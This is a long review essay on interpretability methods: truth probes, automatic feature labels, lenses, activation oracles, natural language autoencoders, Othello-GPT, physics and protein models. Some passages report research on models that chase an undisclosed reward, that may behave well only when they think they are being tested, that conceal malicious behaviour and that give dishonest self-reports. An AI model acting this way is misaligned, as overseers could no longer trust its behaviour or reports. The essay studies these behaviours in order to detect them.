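Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that this kind of research starts in the wrong place. If researchers find a state that usually tracks the truth, fits with similar states and affects what the model says about many subjects, it could be a belief, but it could also be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. For example, a lawyer may accept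 in court that her client is innocent while privately doubting it.

Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by what makes each one change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. A probe trained on isolated true and false sentences can't detect this difference, because the stakes never change. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should begin with behaviour in many settings and use internal methods to explain it. For a language model, they suggest varying its training and standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can access.

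One of their examples comes from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields to avoid interfering with one another, and researchers had mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. By observing how the fish caught prey, they learned that broad signals mostly came from other fish and that prey produced narrow ones. They then tried narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

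This objection is strong against probes but weaker against interventions. Raising the stakes in a prompt is itself an experiment, and a researcher can patch a state at the same time to test whether that state causes the change in behaviour. Williams and colleagues note that researchers already use effects on behaviour to check their claims about internal components, so the contrast between studying mechanisms and studying behaviour is misleading. Behaviour can also be ambiguous, as with the two adding networks, which gave the same answer to every input and could be distinguished only by patching. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods may produce important results, but deny that these are even the largest part of the explanation.

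Their objection does create a problem for the idea that experiments can replace human concepts. A researcher who wants to know whether a state is a belief or an acceptance has to understand the distinction before she can design settings in which the two would have different effects.

### "True" and "widely believed"

The same problem arises with the simpler label "true". Researchers train a probe on statements that people marked as true or false, find a direction that separates them, and call it a truth direction. But most of the true statements they use are also widely believed. Friedman and Duede suggest that labels like "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts" might fit the data about equally well.

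Intervening on the direction may not show whether it stands for "true" or "widely believed". Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark changed activations along such directions and got models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This shows that the directions can control the output, but someone who thought a direction stood for "widely believed" would have predicted the same result, because a model that normally affirms what most people believe should affirm a false statement once the model represents that statement as popular.

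The two labels give different predictions only for some statements:

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Goldfish can remember things for months | Yes | No |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | No | Yes |

A few common myths, such as those about goldfish and the Great Wall, might show whether the direction stands for truth or popular belief, which a thousand more statements about which country a city is in wouldn't do. If the direction groups the Great Wall myth with true statements, it may stand for popular belief, or it may stand for truth in a model that has the facts wrong. It would help to choose myths that the model labels false when asked directly.

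Researchers have already been misled by another pair of labels, "true" and "false". "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, 2023) presented probes that could distinguish true from false statements. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tried such probes on statements containing "not", and the probes failed. In the original affirmative statements, truth must have coincided with something else that the probes had learned to detect.

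In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of several models, using statements like "The city of Paris is in France." They scored the probes on a scale where 1 means ranking every true statement above every false one, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means ranking every false statement above every true one. In a 32-layer version of Llama 3.1, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. But on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0.

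A score of 0 is more informative than a score of 0.5, because it means the probes detected something relevant but classified the statements backwards. This would happen if they tracked whether the city matches the country, since a match makes an affirmative statement true and a negated one false. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

This also changes how to interpret a 2024 study by Lennart Bürger and others, which found two truth directions in a model, a general one and one that reverses when a statement contains "not". Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7 the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which the earlier study had used, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. The two directions therefore seem to reflect a stage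 in the model's processing rather than a fixed way of representing truth.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success with negation depends more on the model than on the probe, and tests this on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It counts any score above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. Poulis and colleagues report that the study found strong generalisation across simple logical changes and weaker generalisation to harder sets of questions.

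It isn't clear that models have a single truth direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth, and several kinds of lying. Probes trained on one kind often transferred poorly to another, but a probe trained on all of them together performed well. The narrower directions were more effective for steering. Researchers who choose the direction with the largest effect on the output could therefore easily end up with one that covers only part of what people mean by "true".

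Collecting more affirmative statements would not have revealed the problem with negation; someone had to think of trying "not". A computer could search for inputs on which a probe's output differs from the model's answers, without any theory about why, and would probably find negated sentences. Someone would still have to notice what those sentences had in common. A language model might be able to do that too, but it would be using concepts it learned from human writing.

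"Widely believed by experts" is harder to separate from "true" than popular belief is, because researchers usually rely on experts to know which statements are true. They would need cases in which they know the experts are wrong. Arithmetic may help a little, since hardly anyone has a view about whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 until they work it out. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions became less reliable when judging a statement required several steps of counting or calculation. This would be expected if the directions tracked received opinion, but Poulis and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of the tasks, and the models may not have worked out the answers.

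Theories of content offer another way to choose between the labels, based on how the direction came to be useful. A model that learns to predict text has to predict people's mistakes too, so where most people are wrong, popular belief is a better guide than the truth. On Millikan's theory, that is a reason to think the direction means "widely believed". If the model was also rewarded in training for correct solutions to mathematical problems, tracking the truth would have been useful as well, which makes "true" more plausible. A researcher would have to check the model's training records to find out.

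## Language models, whose inputs and outputs are already in human language

A language model learns mostly from human writing, and people prompt it and read its answers in languages they know. Every run therefore pairs a readable text with the activations it causes, and a researcher can produce as many of these pairs as she likes. If these pairs count as a kind of parallel text, a researcher reading a language model isn't working without a bilingual text, and the comparison with the Indus script was misleading.

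This is largely right, but the text and activations in a pair don't have the same content, unlike the Greek and Egyptian on the Rosetta Stone. For example, the word "spider" isn't in the riddle about webs, but something corresponding to it appears in the activations. The Philae obelisk is a closer comparison because its two inscriptions overlapped but weren't translations of each other.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, makes the difference precise. Suppose that Y is the answer to a question that the text T settles, such as whether the user asked about trademarks. If h is an activation that the text caused, and Z is any description written from h alone, then

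I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T)

where I is the amount of information that each provides about Y. The activation can't add anything on questions like this, because the text already answers them. Researchers read activations to find out things the text doesn't settle, such as what the model is planning, and for those the pair has no readable half.

### Labels written from examples

The most direct way to use the parallel text is to label a feature from the passages on which it is most active. A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features for a single layer, so researchers usually have another language model write the labels. That model also uses each label to predict how active the feature will be on other passages, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. The human language comes from the passages and from the labelling model's vocabulary,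 and neither the labelling nor the scoring involves intervening on the network.

As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out, a good score doesn't show whether a label describes what the feature does or only something that tends to accompany it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, from January 2026, checked labels of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B. Some were good. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Others were not:

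| Automatic label | What the tests found |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | Also active on "coffin"; suppressing it made the model avoid the word and write "casket" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | Active on "mor", as in "morsel" and "morals" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | Active on exposure in photography, and suppressing it removed the word there too |
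| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Inactive on "coffee" alone, active on "cup of poison" |
| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | Active on over 96% of all tokens |

In the coffin case, the effect of steering matched the feature's activity rather than its label, which helped expose the mistake. This worked because the researchers could read the word "casket". Steering could be erratic. Turning up a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and to tennis only at double the strength. Three features in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee" but were active on different words and had different effects. The researchers chose their examples by hand, so the study doesn't show how common bad labels are.

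Researchers can find that a feature responds to "coffin" without an intervention, but they have to think of trying the word. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* partly automates this by looking for near misses, sentences that resemble those that activate a feature but should leave it inactive. Near misses are good for ruling out labels that are too broad, a common fault in automatic labelling.

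### Reading activations through the model's own vocabulary

A language model's final step is to multiply its last activation by a matrix, W_U, which gives a score for every token. The logit lens applies this step early, to an activation h from an intermediate layer, and lists the tokens with the highest scores:

top tokens of W_U · norm(h)

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model normally does first. The words come from the model's own output matrix, whose vocabulary is already in human language, so no annotator or second model chooses them. However, the method assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates, and in early layers it often gives lists of words that make no sense.

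The Jacobian lens corrects for this with a measurement of causes. For each layer ℓ, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines a matrix

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The derivative measures how a small change at position t in layer ℓ affects the final layer at position t′, which is either t or a later position, and E is the average over positions and prompts. The lens then scores tokens by W_U · norm(J_ℓ h), so the logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity. Averaging matters because a state's effect in a single prompt depends on that prompt's content, while the average shows what the state generally makes the model more likely to write.

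An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a matrix to each layer, but trains it to predict the model's output from the activation. It tends to show the final answer and miss the intermediate steps. A matrix fitted this way will use anything that correlates with the output, whereas a derivative responds only to what would change the output.

Swapping tests show that the labels on these directions are often useful. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, swapping directions made the expected answer the model's top choice 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

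Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as replacing "spider" with "ant", worked about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then works out how many legs it has. It is also evidence against a shortcut in which the "spider" direction includes a little of the direction for "8", so that swapping in "ant" changes the answer without any reasoning about legs.

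On a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model identify the passage as French, give "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", and name Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have had another representation of the language that the swap didn't affect. Intervention was needed to find out which tasks used the state that the lens had labelled.

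### Concepts without a token

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a partial replication by Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He and two junior researchers reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model, but not the results on poetry and arithmetic. They think their own errors or the weaker model may explain the failures. On questions that required two facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the results on this model are weaker evidence against the shortcut.

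Nanda thinks the lens only approximates the model's concepts, since concepts need not match tokens one to one. Many models split numbers into digits, for example, and so have no token for twenty-two, although they probably represent it. Qwen, by contrast, has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, such as "what does it mean", and his team found that these appeared in the lens when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous sentences. Steering against them made the model more likely to miss a joke. These results are preliminary, but Nanda suspects that English models have similar states that the lens can't show because no single token expresses them.

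*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to longer phrases. Someone must still have a phrase for the concept, or a method must find one in the text. A state that matched no human phrase would still get a list of the nearest available words, and that list might look as convincing as one for a state that did match.

### Answering questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what language a text is in. They insert the activation into the oracle's prompt where a word would normally go. Training requires known answers, which researchers get from the original context. For example, if an earlier message asked the assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, the oracle should be able to predict from a later activation that paradoxes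 are coming.

An oracle is exposed to human language through its training answers and again through each new question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that rewording a question could move an oracle's score by 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked why an assistant had given a particular answer about electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Questions also contain hints, so an oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can easily guess "yes".

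Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, try to reduce such inventions by reconstructing the source text from the activation and having a separate model answer from that text. Their method outperformed the best alternative by up to 17.1 percentage points at recovering the gist of texts and up to 9.3 points at recovering details. It has the advantage that people can inspect the reconstructed text. But the source text is the readable half of the text-activation pair, and researchers usually have it already.

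### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder is an attempt to get descriptions without known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the method in May 2026. It uses two language models, both adapted from copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of it in English.
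- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.

According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, researchers can't check a description directly, because they don't know what the activation encodes. They count it as good if the reconstruction is close. The training loss is

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's description, AR(z) is the reconstructor's output, and E is an average over activations and descriptions. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this distance, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small distances.

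The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average had a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor had one of 0.15, the score would be 0.7.

The loss doesn't require the description to be in English or to be related in meaning to the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the score rose. They therefore added an earlier stage, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned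 to produce the activations from the summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their instructions to Claude were leading.

This stage brought the variance explained to about 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty in the main training discouraged the verbalizer from moving too far from its initial way of writing. The method therefore starts with a parallel text that pairs each activation with an English summary, then trains without one.

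In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner replaced the summaries with implausible ones to test how much depends on them. Of the statements their autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B then produced, 99.3% were implausible, yet it reconstructed activations almost as well as the standard version, scoring 0.68 against 0.70. Only 7.6% of the standard version's claims counted as plausible. At least for this small model, good reconstruction didn't make the verbalizer's English plausible.

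### Swapping "rabbit" and "mouse"

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can detect a consistent relabelling. Suppose the verbalizer writes "mouse" wherever it would have written "rabbit", and the other way round, and the reconstructor reverses the exchange before doing anything else. The relabelling σ and its inverse cancel:

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

where AV is the verbalizer. Every reconstruction is the same as before, but anyone who reads the descriptions will think that the model has mice in mind. The exclusive-or network had the same problem with true and false.

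Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for private codes. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the reconstruction score dropped only a little. This is good evidence against information hidden in the choice or order of words, but these tests wouldn't detect a relabelling that treated all the words for rabbits alike.

Editing a description could detect one. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ, and steered with it:

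h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α is the strength. At sufficient strength the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering succeeded about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

If the labels had been swapped, the original description would have mentioned a mouse. Changing that word to "rabbit" would have pushed the model towards writing "mouse", and the researchers would have noticed. The experiment can therefore show whether the labels are swapped, which reconstruction cannot, but only to someone who can read the poem.

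The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made that word more likely. A second test avoids this problem. Claude's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for a random odd number. Claude usually gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference at a single token. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random vector.

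They conclude that the description captures a belief about the reward, formed before the model chooses a number. Šekrst and Geld think the result is also compatible with a representation of the instructions, or a disposition to give a certain kind of answer. Their more cautious reading seems right. The result also depends on the assumption that the model seeks rewards, since a model that avoided them would have responded the other way. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

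### False claims about the text

Descriptions often include false claims about the text, and these are easy to check. For example, one description of a passage on Korean history included the false claim that the passage referred to a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

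Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be much use for checking individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that only about 2% of specific claims affected the reconstruction in an autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. If changing a claim doesn't affect the reconstruction, training doesn't penalise the verbalizer for getting it wrong.

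Šekrst and Geld's explanation is that a description only has to identify an activation. Suppose a description lists words on which a state is active, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list may be enough for the reconstructor. A false account of the state's purpose could then replace the second part without lowering the score much, provided the new wording pointed to roughly the same region of activation space.

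Denamganaï tested whether descriptions of a model's activations help a reader distinguish a true account of a conversation from close alternatives, such as one that replaces "trademark" with "copyright". The reader was a language model. Its scores were scaled so that 0% matched its performance with an unrelated description and 100% was a perfect ranking. With the descriptions, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from.

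He also tried asking whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. The text didn't settle this, but he could check by running the model again without the hint. A simple probe detected the hint's influence in the activations, yet the descriptions never mentioned it.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report more favourable evidence in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They built activations by analogy, in the style of "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and the verbalizer's descriptions mostly named the expected target and rarely the subtracted word. No ordinary prompt had produced these activations, so the verbalizer wasn't just reproducing text that went with them.

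The descriptions have also helped researchers find flawed training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led researchers to suspect that some training examples had translated prompts but untranslated responses. They found such examples in the training data, which gave them evidence that didn't depend on the descriptions being accurate.

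### Whether a model believes it is being tested

Safety researchers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it thinks it is in a test. For this question there is no training file to look up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say plainly that they can't compare their measurements with ground truth, because the model's beliefs are unobservable. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the model as aware if any of them referred to a test. Then they tried three manipulations that ought to change the belief:

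- They compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. It also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests.
- They steered the model towards or away from a direction computed from prompts which stated that it was being tested. The measure rose and fell as expected on all six tests they tried.
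- They made test prompts more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests, though several of the differences were within the noise.

This is reasonable evidence that some state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts, or the format of a benchmark, would respond the same way. The two coding sessions add another possibility, that the measure responds to testing as a topic. An exam question pasted in by a student would help separate these explanations, because it looks like a test but comes from a real user.

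A state's effects on behaviour are also relevant. Gurnee and colleagues report that ablating lens directions such as "fake" and "fictional" could bring out malicious behaviour the model had otherwise concealed. One would expect this if the model had been behaving well because it thought the situation was a test. Nanda warns that such an ablation may work partly by stopping the model from writing those words, which would affect whatever it wrote next.

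Šekrst and Geld argue that the advice to confirm descriptions by other means is easiest to follow where it matters least. Researchers can check a planned rhyme by reading the next line, but they usually have ground truth about a hidden objective only when they planted the objective themselves.

### Asking the model about an injected state

Language models can also answer questions about their own states. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the lens direction for "lightning" to the activations on the user's message, the model reported lightning. It named the injected concept in most trials.

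This is weaker evidence than it seems that the direction stands for lightning. The lens identified the direction by its effect of making the model more likely to write "lightning", so the definition nearly guarantees that the word will appear in the report. The timing is more informative, because the model wrote the word where it fit in the report and not earlier in its reply, as it might have if the injection had simply made the word more likely everywhere.

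In another version, the researchers derived each direction from prompts such as "Tell me about lightning" by recording the activation after the prompt and subtracting the average for other concepts. The label came from a word in the prompt and the report from a word in the answer, so the two could have disagreed. They then split each direction into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but injecting it produced correct reports almost as often as injecting the pure lens direction. The remainder produced few correct reports, even at much greater strength. A model may therefore represent something without being able to report it, so a report of nothing unusual is poor evidence that nothing unusual is present.

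Whether a report counts as independent evidence depends on what we can compare it with. Šekrst and Geld describe experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected. The experimenters knew these explanations were wrong because they had recorded the original choice. Researchers have a similar record when they inject a state into a model. They have no such record for a state that arises naturally, so the model's report about it is another output to interpret, though an unusually convenient one because it is in English.

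Reports about how a model reached an answer deserve less trust than reports about which concept is present. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with what it had done. A report can also be dishonest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that a verbalizer will be honest even when the original model isn't, because training rewards the verbalizer for describing the activation fully. That is plausible, but the same training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

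### A model without its token table

A language model receives text as numbers. Software outside the network looks up each token's number in a table and uses the same table to turn the network's output back into text. Suppose a researcher has the whole network and a large library of texts encoded in these numbers, but has lost the table.

She can still compute the Jacobian lens, but it now labels one direction "token 4817" instead of "spider". Swapping in the direction for token 9026 changes the model's answer from token 23 to token 21. She can also find out which tasks use the direction for token 4817, at what depth they use it, and which other directions behave like it. She could still learn most of what Gurnee and colleagues found about how the model is organised, but not that any of it was about spiders.

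A few entries from the table would help her a great deal, as a few town names helped Ventris. If she guessed that the texts were in English, she could perhaps use her knowledge of English to recover the rest of the table from how often tokens occur together, much as people solve ciphers.

Intervention helps with two of the jobs that a bilingual text does: dividing the network into usable units and checking claims about how they work together. The meanings come from the human language that the model shares with its readers. Checking a meaning takes both intervention and the shared language, as when someone suppresses a "coffee" feature and then reads "casket" in the model's output.

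The shared language helps much more with some meanings than with others. For "spider", the table leads to millions of sentences about spiders. For "believes that this is a test", it leads to many sentences about tests and beliefs, but none in which researchers already know the model had that belief.

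## Networks trained on no human language

Some networks have no table that matches tokens to words. They take in and produce game moves, fluid measurements or amino acid sequences. A researcher who patches one of them gets a different move or pressure as output, and has to look outside the network for words to describe it.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. One player has black discs and the other white, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the mover's own. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced a network that learned to predict legal moves in Othello. Its training data contained only lists of moves from games in which a program picked every move at random, with no information about a board.

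The researchers trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. They chose this target partly because a program that works out the board from the moves is easy to write. Non-linear probes were right up to 98.7% of the time. Linear probes were right only about 75% of the time, compared with 62% for always guessing a square's most likely state. The network seemed to store the board in a non-linear code.

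The linear probes had the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, asked instead whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), and linear probes were then right up to 99.6% of the time. The two sets of labels are related like this:

| Whose disc | Whose turn | Colour of the disc |
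|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black's | Black |
| Theirs | Black's | White |
| Mine | White's | White |
| Theirs | White's | Black |

A disc is black if it is mine or if it is White's turn, but not both. This is an exclusive-or, which a linear probe cannot compute from the two facts. Nanda suspects that the non-linear probes had been extracting both facts and combining them.

To test whether the network used this information, researchers changed the colour of a disc in the activations and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed across 1,000 positions. Without an edit, it averaged 2.72 errors per position. The 2022 method, which adjusts the activations until a non-linear probe reads the new colour, reduced this to 0.12. The simpler method of adding a "mine" or "theirs" vector reduced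 it to 0.10.

The edits worked about equally well under either set of labels. This isn't surprising, because on Black's turn, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from theirs to mine, and the same moves become legal. The better evidence for "mine" is that each layer needed only one vector per square for both players' turns. If that vector meant "black", it would turn a disc black on White's turn too, and it doesn't, so intervention can rule out that label. But the researchers got the vector by training a probe on "mine" and "theirs", so somebody had to think of those labels first.

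Nanda describes how this happened in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. He took a game, changed its last move so that a certain square was no longer legal, and patched activations between the two versions. Patching one neuron alone recovered 75% of the difference. He then looked at the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, on which this neuron was most active. Some had a black disc on one square and a white one diagonally next to it, while others had the colours reversed, and within a game the neuron tended to be active on every other move. He doesn't remember exactly how he thought of reversing the colours on alternate turns before averaging the boards, but doing so made the pattern clear.

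Patching led him to that neuron much faster than browsing would have. But he labelled it by looking at boards, after playing Othello for up to an hour. He still thought of the discs as belonging to the "next" and "previous" player, and Chris Olah suggested "my" and "their" instead. No experiment on the network could show which pair of words is better, because both pairs refer to the same discs.

A person might also have found the label from the rules, without any experiment. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that a move's legality depends only on which discs are the mover's. Nanda and colleagues call the original choice of black and white an example of "projecting our preconceptions". They also imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear code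 for distance, or a linear code for squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law.

The network seems to use some unidentified shortcut along with its internal board. Late in a game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could first read the whole board correctly. But editing the board still changed its predictions in the second half of games.

Othello is a favourable case for the view that causes and effects fix what a state stands for. Suppose a researcher who had never heard of the game worked out from experiments that the tokens correspond to places on a grid, that each place has three possible states, and what makes a place change state. She would then know the rules of Othello. She wouldn't know that people call it a game or which way up they print the board, but it is hard to name anything important she would be missing. Othello would be the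 same game with red and green discs, whereas with a pressure or a protein it matters what the numbers measure.

### Vortices in a physics model

*Physics Steering* (November 2025) studied Walrus, a network trained on simulations of 16 physical systems, including heated fluids and exploding stars. Walrus predicts a system's next state from its recent states. Its inputs and outputs are quantities such as pressure and velocity at each point of a grid.

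The researchers started with shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. They chose simulations in which the fluid rolled up into vortices and others in which it stayed smooth. They then subtracted the average activation for the smooth simulations from the average for those with vortices to get a steering vector, Δ.

Subtracting Δ from the activations during a new run made the vortices fade, and subtracting it more strongly made them fade more. Adding Δ produced vortices in a flow that would otherwise have stayed smooth. The second result is stronger evidence than the first. Walrus predicts changes from one moment to the next, so suppressing all change would also have left the fluid smooth.

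They found a direction for speed in the same way, by sampling one simulation at two frame rates. Adding the speed direction made a vortex form earlier. A direction for diffusion blurred or sharpened the boundary between fluids.

People supplied the label "vortex" before the experiment began, by deciding how to group the simulations. But when the researchers averaged Δ over all positions and added it to a simulated chemical reaction, small moving blobs turned into spirals, although the system had no fluid in which a vortex could form. They suggest that the network may have a more general representation of "rotation" or "spiralling". As with the coffee feature that was also active on coffins, an intervention showed that a label was too narrow, and a person recognised what had appeared instead.

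Another result counts against a simple reading of Δ. Subtracting the version that kept the vector's spatial layout made areas of high and low pressure change places. It should have evened out the pressure, because a weaker vortex would disturb it less. The averaged vector didn't cause this inversion, though it made smaller and less well-formed vortices. An experimenter who didn't know how pressure behaves around a vortex would have had no reason to find the inversion odd.

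The researchers judged all this by looking at pictures. They leave open whether Walrus adds a realistic disturbance and simulates what follows, simulates some altered physics, or just makes the output look more swirly. Scores computed from the predicted velocities would help, but the right formula isn't obvious. *Physics Steering* calls the direction both "vortex" and "vorticity", but vorticity is a fluid's local rate of rotation, which a smooth shear flow also has. A score based on vorticity alone might therefore fail to separate the two groups of simulations that the vector came from.

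### Protein features with and without labels

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by filling in letters that researchers have hidden. Its training doesn't include descriptions of what proteins do, and people can't read the strings as they would a sentence. However, researchers have spent decades building databases of what particular proteins and their parts do.

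*InterPLM* (2024) compared features from such a model with one of these databases, Swiss-Prot. Up to 2,548 features in a single layer matched a Swiss-Prot concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The researchers repeated the comparison on models with random weights and found no features for biological concepts, so the matches aren't just what one gets by trying thousands of features against hundreds of labels. (Hundreds of features in the random models did match individual amino acids, which are there in the input for any network to pick up.)

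One group of features in *InterPLM* matched nothing in Swiss-Prot. The researchers worked out that the group was related to glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Biologists already had this concept, but the program's list of labels didn't include it.

The share of features that get a label depends heavily on who or what labels them. *RumiFold* (2026) matched features of the protein model ESM-C with Swiss-Prot and could label 21.3% of them. That figure is probably too low, because a feature was marked down whenever it was active on something the database didn't record. For another set of features from the same family of models, *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 described all 16,384. But a language model asked for a description will nearly always write one, so the 100% doesn't measure how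 many features match a human concept. Neither figure rests on interventions, and *RumiFold* states that nobody had ablated or added any of its features.

*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looked for features that matched 476 Swiss-Prot concepts. It found matches for 233 of them in a model with 3 billion parameters, but for no more than 95 in one with 8 million. At least over this range, the larger model's features matched more of what biologists know.

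In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026), Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee carried out the most thorough search for other kinds of description. They took 10,240 features from each layer of a small protein model. Database labels for whole proteins described about 56% of them. They then tried recurring patterns of letters, location along the chain, the shape of the folded chain nearby, and database labels for individual positions. This raised the share of features with some description to between 87% and 95% in the three layers they report.

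These leftovers are the best candidates for features that humans cannot describe, but they aren't very strong ones. Setlur and colleagues tried only a handful of methods, and one of them, based on shape, accounted for thousands of features that the databases missed. Another method might do the same, and it is hard to see how anyone could rule out every possible description. The test for counting a feature as described was also weak, since the description only had to predict the feature's activity better than chance. A typical feature is active on about 1% of positions, so a description could easily pass this test and still be wrong most of the time, and some of the described features may be nearly as poorly understood as the leftovers.

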